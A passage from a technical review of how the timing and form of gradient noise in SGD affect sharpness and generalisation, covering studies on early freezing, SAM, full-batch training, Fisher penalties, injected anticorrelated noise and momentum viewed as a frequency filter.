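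In a similar experiment in 2016, Keskar and colleagues switched from small to large batches partway through training, and also found that a few noisy epochs were not enough to improve generalisation. They also tracked sharpness, and found that small-batch and large-batch runs were about equally sharp while the loss was still high. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch run but stayed roughly level and then declined in the small-batch run. They interpreted this as exploration followed by convergence, which is close to Yang and colleagues' account ten years later. Neither group tested a switch from weak to strong noise, so their experiments don't show whether later noise would have worked too.

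### How noise strength changes the freezing time

Yang and colleagues also trained the same network at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 1,000 (the full training set). They ran each setting 20 times from the same starting weights. The 20 solutions were very similar when the noise was weak and made increasingly different mistakes as it got stronger. Stronger noise also led to flatter solutions and delayed freezing.

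This version of the paper defines the freezing time as the first step at which the training loss falls below 0.1. Bouncing raises the loss in a noisy run, so a noisy run can cross the threshold later even if its weights never move to a different valley. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern with other thresholds, but any threshold on the loss has this problem. Another version of the paper avoids it by defining freezing in terms of the similarity of the continued copies, and it also finds that more noise delays freezing.

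Test accuracy varied only weakly across the grid. Stronger noise gave a higher best accuracy, but the map of the grid shows the best of 20 runs at each setting, and a maximum depends on the spread of the runs as well as their average. If two settings have the same average accuracy but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 points, the best of 20 runs will typically lie about 0.2 points above the average at the first and 0.9 at the second. Stronger noise made the solutions more diverse, so some of its advantage could come from a wider spread in accuracy. The same applies to the map of flatness, which also shows maxima. At a learning rate of 0.05, Yang and colleagues also plotted all the runs, and smaller batches gave flatter and more accurate solutions there.

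The two-valley model fits these results without either valley becoming unstable. In 2,000 simulated runs per setting, half starting on each side of the ridge, the model reproduced both the flatter endpoints and the later freezing under stronger noise. The pattern held as long as noise increased with curvature, even if not in exact proportion. Yang and colleagues assumed the shape of the valleys, so the agreement shows that the mechanism is possible, not that the network works this way.

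### When the region becomes fixed

Larger networks also settle into a region early. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained each to the end with a different random order of examples and random changes to the images. Both copies kept the noise, and only the random draws differed.

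They then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights, w₁ and w₂. The network at position α has weights αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, and they tried 30 values of α between 0 and 1. The instability is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst point between them has 30%, the instability is 22 percentage points. They counted an instability below 2 points as stable, meaning that both copies had reached the same connected region of low error.

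With k = 0, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. In all the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Each of them became stable later:

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
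| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

Copies made later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, they trained every copy for a full-length run and restarted the learning rate schedule, whatever the value of k. The results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from the original ones. So the pattern came from something that had changed in the network by step 1,000 or 2,000, not from the remaining training time.

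This is the clearest evidence that early noise selects a region, because the copies stayed in the same region even though they continued to train with different noise. It provides little evidence about whether stronger early noise selects a better region, since every copy of a network trained at the same noise strength. At a fixed strength, the choice of region seems to matter little. ResNet-20 reached 91.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three starting points, and the accuracies should have varied more if the regions differed much in quality.

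Frankle and colleagues found a link between stability and accuracy in pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed. A ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights was unstable when trained from their initial values, and its accuracy was 3.2 points below the full network's. When training started from the values those weights had at around step 500 of the full network's training, the pruned network was stable and matched the full network's accuracy. In these networks, sensitivity to early noise went together with lower accuracy, but this does not show that the noise caused it.

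The timing also limits how much the choice of region can explain. The ResNet-20 run trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 32,000 steps before the first cut, and 30,000 of those steps came after its region was fixed. Smith and colleagues likewise kept the starting learning rate for half of each run. If noise helps throughout such a long phase, most of its benefit must arise within one region.

The regions also may not be isolated. Frankle and colleagues cite work that found curved paths of constant error between networks trained from different starting points, and they expect such paths between their own networks.

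### The break-even point

Early training can also affect curvature without determining which valley the weights end up in. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) assume that the curvature along the steepest direction keeps rising until SGD becomes unstable there. They call this moment the break-even point. The instability then pushes the weights towards lower curvature, so the curvature never exceeds its level at the break-even point.

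For a learning rate η, a batch size B and N training examples, SGD is stable along the steepest direction if

(1 − ηh)² + s²η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

where h is the average curvature in that direction and s² is the variance of the curvature across single examples. With the full batch the second term vanishes, which leaves the familiar limit h ≤ 2/η. Smaller batches make the second term larger, so SGD reaches the limit at a lower curvature.

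In the earlier valley, where half the examples have zero curvature and the other half have twice the average, s equals h. For a large training set, the condition then becomes h ≤ (2/η)/(1 + 1/B). At a learning rate of 0.1, the highest stable curvature is 20 for full-batch descent, 19.8 for a batch of 100, 16 for a batch of 4 and 10 for a batch of 1. Noise therefore makes the break-even point come earlier, but in this example only very small batches make it much earlier.

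Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the gradient covariance during training. The covariance eigenvalue measures how much gradients vary along their most variable direction. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the Hessian eigenvalue peaked at about 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at about 211 with 0.01. The covariance eigenvalue peaked at 0.68 and 3.30 respectively. The Hessian peaks are close to the stability limits for full-batch gradient descent, 20 and 200, so the step size alone could explain most of the difference between them.

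The effect of batch size is more relevant to noise. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that smaller batches lowered both the peak of the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the variance of the gradients. Measured with batches of 128, the total variance peaked at 5.56 after training with batches of 10 and at 10.86 after training with batches of 100. Training with noisier gradients thus led to weights at which the gradients of different batches agreed more. The noise in each step was still about five times as strong for the network trained on batches of 10, because its variance was about half as large at equal batch size, but a batch ten times smaller multiplies the variance by ten.

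Both quantities peaked early, when training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 60%. The learning-rate pattern also appeared in the language model BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs and in an image network trained on ImageNet, though these larger tests did not vary the batch size.

Jastrzębski and colleagues emphasise the early phase, but they compare whole runs with different settings. An early peak shows when curvature stops rising, but not whether curvature late in training depends on the noise before the peak or on the noise still acting at the end. Separating these requires changing the noise partway through training. They also left the effect on generalisation to future work, so the break-even point supports a claim about early curvature and gradient variance, not about test accuracy.

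### Changing the batch size after the curvature has levelled off

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) trained networks on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed the batch size or the learning rate η partway through. They tracked the ordinary sharpness and Batch Sharpness, a batch-based measure that settles at 2/η in SGD.

Reducing the batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η made the training loss spike. Batch Sharpness jumped and then returned to about 2/η, while the ordinary full-batch sharpness settled lower than before. The full-batch sharpness had been below the stability limit all along, and the limit had not moved because the learning rate was unchanged, so a rule based only on full-batch curvature would predict no reaction. The noise of the smaller batches was enough to make the weights leave the region they were in.

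The spikes occurred only if the switch came after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. Before that, stronger noise only made the weights bounce more widely around the same path. In these networks, extra noise could thus move the weights to a flatter region after the initial rise in curvature had ended, which is later than the early-noise claim suggests.

Increasing the batch size partway through had the opposite effect. Batch Sharpness dropped at first, and then both measures began to rise again. So part of the flatness that the smaller batches had produced disappeared once the noise fell.

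After the learning rate was cut, the ordinary sharpness rose but levelled off below the value it would have reached if the whole run had used the smaller rate. Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that the final sharpness depends on the path of training as well as the current settings. Early training could therefore have a lasting effect, though a weaker one than complete freezing would produce.

They did not connect these changes to test accuracy, and they used SGD without momentum on image classification. Their runs also differ from those of Yang and colleagues in ways that could explain the disagreement about late noise. The 1,000-digit network had almost finished learning by the time it froze, so little batch noise was left to move the weights. In the CIFAR-10 runs, training was still at the edge of stability, with plenty of noise, when the batch size changed.

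### Flat regions found only at the end

The late effect is clearest with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. SAM moves the weights a small distance ρ uphill along the batch gradient and computes a new gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies the new gradient to them. In a sharp valley the gradient grows quickly on the way uphill, so the weights take a larger step.

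The case of a single weight in a valley of curvature h shows why this rules out sharp valleys. In a simplified form of SAM that theorists often use, SAM moves uphill by ρ times the gradient, and a full-batch step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh(1 + ρh). The weight can settle only if ηh(1 + ρh) is below 2. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the limit on the curvature is about 12.4, compared with 20 without SAM.

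Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, switched between ordinary SGD and SAM at different epochs, keeping the total number of epochs, initial weights and batch order fixed. In one experiment, they trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 175 epochs and then with SAM for the last 25. Its test error was close to that of a network trained with SAM for all 200 epochs. Even one to five epochs of SAM at the end were enough, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell about as far as with SAM throughout.

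They also tested the reverse order, which most of the noise experiments did not. Networks trained with SAM for most of the run and then with SGD had substantially higher test error and sharpness than networks trained with SAM throughout, even when SAM covered the first 80% of training. So almost all of SAM's benefit came from the end of the run, and the networks lost most of the flatness they had gained earlier.

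Zhou and colleagues explain the late effect as movement within a single valley. When training switches to SAM, the sharp solution that SGD had reached becomes unstable. The loss rises briefly, and the weights then settle at a flatter point. The researchers found no loss barrier on the straight line from the SGD solution to the SAM solution, and the curvature decreased steadily along it. A network that can no longer leave its valley can therefore still become much flatter, which weakens the argument that confinement to a valley fixes the network's final flatness.

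Their theorem also has a consequence for ordinary batch noise. Without the uphill move, it says that SGD can stay at a solution that fits every example only if

sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues ≤ B/(η²γ),

where γ measures how closely the noise lines up with the curvature. Halving the batch size halves the bound. The condition concerns the batch size and learning rate in use at the end of training and does not depend on how the weights got there. The theorem relies on a linear approximation near the solution and on squared error, but within those limits it predicts that late noise restricts sharpness as well.

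These findings conflict with other work on timing. According to Jastrzębski and colleagues, several studies found that regularisation affects final generalisation disproportionately more at the start of training than later. SAM might differ from those methods. The SAM experiments also do not test gradient noise, because every run by Zhou and colleagues had ordinary batch noise during its SGD phase. A network trained without noise for 175 epochs might not recover as easily in the last 25.

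The label noise experiment by Damian and colleagues comes closer to testing that case, because their first run added noise only after full-batch gradient descent had fitted the training images. That run still caught up with ordinary SGD, so in the scheme of four runs, late noise recovered the whole benefit. But batch noise, unlike label noise, fades as the network fits its data, so late batch noise might work only if it starts before then. None of these experiments directly compares early and late batch noise at the same learning rate, with the same number of noisy steps and the same low-noise ending.

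## Experiments that remove the noise or replace it

Experiments on the timing of gradient noise start from the assumption that the network needs it at some point. Researchers have tested this assumption by training without noise and checking whether the network still matches well-tuned SGD on the test set. They have also replaced the noise with explicit penalties or artificial noise. Comparing these substitutes helps to show which property of the noise matters.

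### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing each gradient over all 50,000 training images. Their SGD baseline ran for 300 epochs with a batch size of 128, momentum of 0.9, a peak learning rate of 0.1, and random flips and shifts of the images. It reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images.

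With the same settings, full-batch descent took only 300 steps in 300 epochs and reached 75.42% accuracy. Geiping and colleagues then changed the training setup one part at a time. They computed batch normalisation over fixed blocks of 128 images so that it added no randomness.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
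| Longer training with a new schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The new schedule raised the learning rate from 0 to 0.4 over 400 steps and then gradually lowered it to about 0.1. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length without changing its direction. Clipping made training more stable, because full-batch training runs close to the edge of stability and the loss sometimes jumps.

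After clipping, the training loss was 0.0017, the same as for SGD, but accuracy was still almost two points lower. Smith and colleagues found the same kind of gap at very large batch sizes.

Geiping and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which closed a little under half of the gap to SGD. The penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients, computed on the fixed blocks, and it comes from the modified loss that SGD in effect minimises. Also doubling the learning rate closed most of the remaining gap. Without the penalty, doubling the rate slightly lowered accuracy, from 93.85% to 93.75%.

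Single runs without one of the ingredients suggest that each is needed. With the penalty but no clipping, accuracy was 91.08%. Replacing clipping with label smoothing or SAM on the full gradient gave no reliable gain. The full recipe also worked without further tuning on a ResNet-50 (96.06%, against 95.65% for SGD) and a DenseNet-121 (96.08%, against 95.80%). On VGG-16 it needed a looser clipping limit and ended half a point below SGD, well within the variation between SGD runs.

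Since the full batch included every training image, any tuning based on accuracy must have used the same held-out images as the final results. In a few runs that ended during a jump in the loss, Geiping and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy instead of the final one. Both choices could favour full-batch training slightly, but neither could explain a rise of 20 points.

### Removing the randomness of data augmentation

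The run that reached 95.68% (95.67% in the paper's conclusion) still contained some randomness. The program flipped and shifted the images at random in every epoch, so each full-batch gradient came from a slightly different version of the training set. Geiping and colleagues therefore ran two further versions without random augmentation during training, one using only the original images and the other using ten augmented copies of each image, fixed before training.

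| Training data | SGD | Full batch with all changes |
|---|---|---|
| New random augmentation every epoch | 95.70% | 95.68% |
| No augmentation | 90.07% | 89.17% |
| Ten fixed augmented copies | 95.20% | 95.11% |

The full-batch runs in the last two rows have no randomness after the starting weights are chosen, apart from tiny rounding differences between computations. Runs that eliminated those differences gave the same accuracy. The gain of about six points from the ten copies must therefore come from the additional data, not from noise. The penalty and clipping also mattered, since longer training alone reached only 88.44% on the ten copies.

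The evidence is slightly weaker for the deterministic runs than for the first row. The 95.11% comes from a single run. Without augmentation, SGD reached only 84.32% at its default learning rate and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues doubled that rate, but they kept the full-batch settings from the earlier experiments. The remaining gap of 0.9 points might shrink with tuning, or it might reflect a small benefit of noise.

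### Whether the penalty copies the noise

These results show that gradient noise is not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10 with these networks. They also answer the main doubt about the experiments of Smith and colleagues, which could not rule out that a different training recipe would make up for the missing noise.

However, the full-batch runs took roughly twenty times as much compute as SGD, although they took 39 times fewer steps. They made ten times as many passes through the data, and the penalty needs a second gradient calculation for every block.

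It is harder to tell whether the penalty works in the same way as the noise. Part of the penalty is the variance between the block gradients, which is the variance of SGD's gradient noise at the same batch size. Full-batch training with the penalty has no gradient noise, but the penalty still pushes the weights towards places where SGD's noise would be small.

The explicit penalty is also about as strong as the noise it replaces. With momentum, the SGD baseline has an effective learning rate of 1.0, so its noise acts roughly like a penalty of 0.25 times the variance of the batch gradient. The explicit penalty, at a learning rate of 0.8 and with blocks of 128, is 0.2 times that variance. The comparison is rough because the formula behind it assumes small learning rates.

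Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, a difference within the variation between runs. This could be because the noise already provided the same benefit, or because this network cannot do much better than 96% with any regulariser. Comparing the penalty with equally tuned penalties unrelated to noise would help to separate these explanations.

If the penalty does copy the noise, the noise matters through its average effect rather than its random kicks. This would count against barrier escape as an explanation of why SGD generalises well, at least on this benchmark, but not against the flatness claim, because the penalty also favours flat regions. Geiping and colleagues offer only weak evidence on flatness. They plot the loss along one random direction, and the plots look flatter after clipping and the penalty. They applied the penalty throughout training,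 so their experiments don't show when in training it matters.

### A penalty on early curvature

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) did test timing in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, using a related penalty. They wanted to explain why networks trained with a small learning rate generalise worse, and focused on the trace of the Fisher information matrix.

To compute this trace, take a training image and draw a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, ignoring the correct label. Then compute the gradient of the loss for that label. The Fisher trace is the average squared length of this gradient over images and drawn labels:

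Fisher trace = average of ‖g(x, ŷ)‖², with ŷ drawn from the network's predictions for x.

In a network with two classes and a single output z, which gives the first class a probability p, the trace of the Fisher information matrix for one image is p(1 − p)‖∇z‖². It is large when p is near 0.5 and z is sensitive to the weights. For the same ‖∇z‖, it is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. In the networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured, it closely followed the trace of the Hessian, so it is a measure of sharpness that takes little computation.

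With a small learning rate, the Fisher trace rose steeply in the first few epochs, and the network later overfitted. Its value in this early phase, which ended between epochs 2 and 7, predicted final test accuracy across runs that varied the learning rate or the batch size.

To test for a causal link, they trained networks at learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one and added a penalty on the Fisher trace. They approximated the trace by the squared length of the batch gradient, using labels sampled from the model's predictions, and recomputed it every ten steps. They also tried an ordinary gradient penalty, which uses the correct labels.

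| Network and dataset | Best learning rate | Small rate | Small rate with gradient penalty | Small rate with Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 56.44% | 56.73% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 47.35% | 49.87% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 75.73% | 79.66% |

The Fisher penalty recovered all the accuracy lost to the small learning rate in these networks and in two others trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracies are low because most runs used no data augmentation.

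Jastrzębski and colleagues then delayed the penalty, starting it after between 1 and 128 epochs. Starting late clearly lowered accuracy and did not close the gap to the best learning rate, although a short delay sometimes helped. In a separate experiment, they trained one network with strong regularisation and another with weak regularisation for 20 epochs, then continued each eight times with weak regularisation. The runs that began with strong regularisation were more likely to end in flatter minima.

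So a late penalty did not recover the benefit, and an early difference had a lasting effect on flatness. This is some of the best evidence that the early phase matters, but it conflicts with the SAM experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where the last few epochs provided almost all of the benefit. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues switched to SAM after training at an ordinary learning rate, while the delayed Fisher penalty was applied to networks trained with a rate that was far too small.

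The size of the early trace does not fully explain test accuracy. In a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the trace peaked at 25 with the best learning rate and at 66 with the Fisher penalty, but test accuracy was almost the same (66.09% and 66.41%). The penalty also does more than reproduce the effect of a large learning rate, since adding it to training at the best learning rate with augmentation raised accuracy by 5.3 points on both TinyImageNet and VGG-11. By contrast, the penalty that Geiping and colleagues added to SGD made almost no difference.

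All of these runs used ordinary SGD, so they mostly replace the effect of the learning rate, not of the noise. One preliminary experiment did vary the batch size. Making the batch ten times larger at the same learning rate lowered the accuracy of the small convolutional network from 76.94% to 73.7% and raised the peak of the Fisher trace. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 78.7%. The learning rate was not tuned for the large batch, apart from a halving that stabilised training, so the result shows that the penalty can make up for a large batch in one network, but not how much of the drop in accuracy came from missing noise.

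Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the penalty works partly by preventing memorisation. When they gave a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.74% to 60.18% and slowed the learning of wrong labels more than that of correct ones. This explanation is closer to Li, Wei and Ma's theory about the order in which a network learns patterns than to the idea that flat regions generalise better.

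### Adding random noise that fades

The opposite approach is to add noise by hand. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, added independent Gaussian noise to the gradient of every weight. At step t the variance of the noise was

σₜ² = c / (1 + t)^0.55,

with c set to 0.01, 0.3 or 1. For c = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.1 at the start, 0.015 after 1,000 steps and 0.004 after 100,000. The noise is therefore concentrated early in training, as the early-noise claim would recommend, and the researchers report that a decaying variance worked better than a fixed one.

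One experiment used a network with 20 hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, with 40 runs per setting. Starting from poorly scaled random weights, adding gradient noise raised the average test accuracy from 43.1% to 52.7%. Starting from carefully scaled weights, it made almost no difference (92.1% without noise and 92.2% with it). When all the weights started at zero, the network learned nothing without noise, and its best run with noise reached 94.5%.

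The added noise helped networks that had trouble learning at all. It also helped several models that answer questions or carry out algorithms. A network trained to multiply binary numbers reached an error below 1% in 58 of 7,290 runs with noise and in 28 without it. Another, which answered questions about tables, improved its accuracy from 95.3% to 98.7% on its five-column task.

Neelakantan and colleagues emphasise that noise can lower the training loss, and they contrast this with the better-known effect of SGD noise on overfitting. Their clearest sign of better generalisation comes from a question-answering network, where the noise lowered the training error from 10.5% to 9.6% and the validation error from 19.5% to 16.6%. With a better two-stage training procedure, the noise changed the validation error by only 0.1 points. The experiments support the view that noise helps networks that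 are hard to train, but provide little evidence on whether it helps a well-tuned network that already fits its data.

Geiping and colleagues also added simple noise to full-batch training. Accuracy without the noise was 75.42%. Additive noise lowered it to 61.41%, while noise proportional to the gradient raised it to 79.25%, still far below SGD. These runs had only 300 steps, so they are not a fair test of such noise in longer training, but they do show that noise without the structure of batch noise does not easily replace it.

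### Noise that undoes itself

Independent noise has a further drawback, which is that it accumulates. If each step adds an independent random push with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a weight and nothing pulls the weight back, its displacement after 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 1. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, avoided this by making each push undo the previous one. They compared two updates:

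independent noise: wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇C(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁

anticorrelated noise: wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇C(wₙ) + (ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ),

where the ξₙ are independent random vectors whose entries have variance σ². In the second update, the pushes over many steps add up to the last ξ minus the first. In the example, the standard deviation of the total displacement is only 0.014, however long training lasts. Consecutive pushes have a correlation of −1/2, because each contains the same ξ with opposite signs.

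Taking differences makes the noise high-frequency, so almost all of it changes quickly from one step to the next. Independent noise has equal power at every frequency, and taking differences multiplies its power at a period of T steps by 4 sin²(π/T). This factor is 4 for noise that changes sign every step, 0.38 for a cycle of 10 steps, 0.004 for a cycle of 100 steps, and zero for a constant push.

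Fast noise of this kind penalises curvature. If z is the position of the weights without the latest random displacement, z = w − ξ, the second update becomes

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η∇C(zₙ + ξₙ).

Each step applies the gradient from a randomly displaced point to the undisplaced weights. Averaged over the displacements, this is close to a gradient step on

C(z) + (σ²/2) · (trace of the Hessian).

For σ = 0.1, the penalty on a single weight is 0.01 in a valley of curvature 2 and 0.05 in a valley of curvature 10. Unlike the penalty from batch noise, it does not shrink as the network fits its training data. With independent noise, the average step has no such penalty term.

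Orvieto and colleagues proved that the squared slope of the penalised loss, averaged over the run, becomes small up to an error of order σ³. They had missed this error term in the first version of the proof. When σ is small, the corrected bound is too loose to show that the method favours flat regions. At any minimum of the original loss, the slope of the penalised loss is of order σ², so its square is of order σ⁴, and sharp and flat minima both satisfy the bound.

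Their second theorem, which is more informative, concerns the loss ½v²‖u‖², where v is a single weight and u is a vector of many weights. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and shorter u makes it flatter. Both kinds of noise perturb v, which creates a gradient that shrinks u. But independent noise also sends every component of u on a random walk, and when there are many components this makes u longer on average. Orvieto and colleagues proved that in that case independent noise drives the weights towards sharper minima, while sufficiently small anticorrelated noise moves them towards flatter ones.

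They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using batches of 7,500 images to approximate full-batch descent. They added noise for 250 epochs and then switched it off so that the weights could settle. In their plots, which have no accompanying table, anticorrelated noise gave higher test accuracy than independent noise or plain gradient descent. It also ended above SGD with a batch size of 128, and the Hessian trace was lower. Tuning the strength of the independent noise did not close the gap. All methods used a learning rate of 0.05, so SGD might have done better with a tuned rate.

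In another run, they began adding noise only at epoch 75, after gradient descent had converged. Anticorrelated noise still brought the test accuracy close to that of SGD. The label noise of Damian and colleagues, which also does not fade, worked late in training too. These results count against a general rule that noise must act early.

*Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) showed that perturbing all the weights at once produces a variance that grows without limit as the network gets wider. Perturbing one randomly chosen layer at each step avoids this problem, and it improved test performance over ordinary training in several networks. In simple models, the curvature penalty turns into familiar penalties that favour simple solutions, such as low-rank matrices. The improvement may therefore come from favouring simple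 solutions as much as from favouring flat ones.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended these methods and has not directly replicated or rebutted the image experiments. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), a single random perturbation per example gave most of the benefit of using many. *Spatial self-organization driven by temporal noise* (2026) reports that a simulated physical system reached lower-energy minima as the noise became more anticorrelated. For SGD with injected noise, *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) proves a generalisation bound that involves the curvature of the loss. The proof covers only strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, so it cannot explain a choice between sharp and flat minima.

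Ordinary batch noise is also slightly anticorrelated. When training goes through the whole dataset before reusing any example, the batches' gradient errors cancel almost exactly over an epoch, provided the weights move little. With 390 batches per epoch, the correlation between any two errors is about −0.003, far weaker than −1/2, and the cancellation mainly removes noise that varies more slowly than an epoch. Geiping and colleagues tested whether this matters by drawing each batch independently instead. SGD reached 95.70% accuracy with either method, so the slowest part of the noise made no measurable difference in their network.

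## Experiments that filter fast-changing gradient components

Some researchers think the useful part of the gradient early in training is the part that changes quickly from step to step. The main evidence comes from the momentum study by Li and colleagues, who trained image networks with filters that weakened or amplified fast changes at different stages of training. They concluded that fast changes help early in training and hurt later, which they noted matches the view of Smith, Elsen and De that noise helps early. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a filter alters more than the balance between fast and slow changes.

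### The gradient as a signal over training steps

The gradient of a single weight, recorded at each training step, is a signal like a sound recording and can be written as a sum of waves. The frequency ω of a wave is 2π divided by the number of steps in one cycle. It ranges from 0 for a constant gradient to π for one that flips sign at every step, which is the fastest possible wave because a cycle needs at least two steps.

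This frequency is unrelated to the frequencies in images or in the function that a network learns. An image has high frequencies if it contains fine texture, and a function has high frequencies if its output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. A network could learn fine textures from a steady gradient, or coarse shapes from one that fluctuates rapidly.

### The gain of momentum

One formula covers both common forms of momentum, the running sum and the running average of past gradients:

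mₜ = u mₜ₋₁ + v gₜ.

Here u is the share of the old value that the optimiser keeps, usually 0.9, and v scales the new gradient: it is 1 for the sum and 1 − u for the average. To find the effect on a wave of frequency ω, let gₜ = e^(iωt), the complex form of such a wave. The rule is linear, so the output settles into a wave of the same frequency, mₜ = H e^(iωt). Substituting both into the rule gives

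H = u H e^(−iω) + v, so H = v / (1 − u e^(−iω)).

The size of H is the gain, the factor by which momentum multiplies the height of the wave:

gain(ω) = |v| / √(1 − 2u cos ω + u²).

With u = 0.9 and v = 1, the gain is 10 for a constant gradient, 8.6 for a cycle of 100 steps, 1.7 for a cycle of 10 steps and 0.53 for a gradient that flips sign every step. The running average has v = 0.1, which makes every gain ten times smaller: 1 for a constant gradient and 0.053 for one that flips sign every step. In both cases, the gain for a constant gradient is 19 times the gain for one that flips sign every step. The two conventions are therefore the same filter with different step sizes. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a suitable change of learning rate makes the two conventions equivalent, but they kept the learning rate the same because practitioners usually set it separately.

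A filter that favours slow changes is called low-pass. Making u negative reverses the preference and gives a high-pass filter.

### What else a filter changes

The gain at frequency zero sets the effective learning rate, because it determines how far the weights move along a gradient that persists.

The gain at the highest frequency sets the stability limit. At the edge of instability in a valley of curvature h, the weight jumps from w to −w at each step. The gradient hw flips sign as well, so the filter multiplies it by the gain at frequency π. The step must then equal 2w, which gives

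highest stable curvature = 2 / (η × gain at π).

At a learning rate η of 0.1, the stability limit on sharpness is 20 for plain SGD and 380 for the averaged form of momentum with u = 0.9, although the two have the same effective learning rate. Since training tends to reach the stability limit, a filter can change the sharpness of the solution even if sampling noise plays no part. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* treats ten optimisers as filters and tries each at 48 learning rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 7, which can separate the effect of a filter's shape from that of its step size. *The Road Taken* (2026) adds that filters combining two timescales need not become unstable at the highest frequency, so the formula above does not cover every optimiser.

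A low-pass filter also removes less gradient noise than it seems to, because it spreads each random error over many steps without cancelling it. With the averaged form and u = 0.9, a random error e in one gradient moves the weight by 0.1ηe in that step, 0.09ηe in the next, and so on. These movements add up to ηe, as in plain SGD. The noise in each update has a standard deviation 77% lower than in plain SGD, but over thousands of steps the random drift of the weights is the same unless the loss pulls them back.

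### Four filters and three schedules

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with a batch size of 128, using three random seeds per setting. The learning rate started at 0.1 and followed the same smooth decay to zero in every run. They compared four filters, whose properties at u = 0.9 follow from the formulas above:

| Filter | Rule | Gain, constant gradient | Gain, sign-flipping gradient | Effective learning rate | Highest stable curvature |
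|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | m = um + (1 − u)g | 1 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 380 |
| High-pass | m = −um + (1 − u)g | 0.053 | 1 | 0.005 | 20 |
| Amplifying low-pass | m = um + g | 10 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 38 |
| Amplifying high-pass | m = −um + g | 0.53 | 10 | 0.053 | 2 |

The amplifying low-pass filter is ordinary momentum, and the low-pass filter is the averaged form.

Li and colleagues either kept u fixed or changed it every epoch for 300 epochs. In the rising schedule, u = t/(t + μ), where t is the step, so filtering starts at zero and strengthens, more slowly when μ is larger. In the falling schedule, u = 1 − (t + 1)/(t + ν), so filtering starts very strong and weakens, more slowly when ν is larger. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

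| Filter | Rising u (μ = 1,000; 10,000; 100,000) | Fixed u (0.3; 0.6; 0.9) | Falling u (ν = 100; 1,000; 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 77.12; 77.06; 76.86 | 76.98; 76.82; 76.84 | 72.58; 70.53; 69.69 |
| High-pass | 51.59; 67.55; 74.72 | 72.46; 65.14; 53.43 | 76.82; 75.92; 70.99 |
| Amplifying low-pass | 76.10; 80.48; 78.02 | 78.01; 79.51; 79.71 | 70.37; 71.53; 76.18 |
| Amplifying high-pass | 75.47; 74.54; 75.97 | 75.68; 74.56; 73.77 | 76.41; 74.00; 68.90 |

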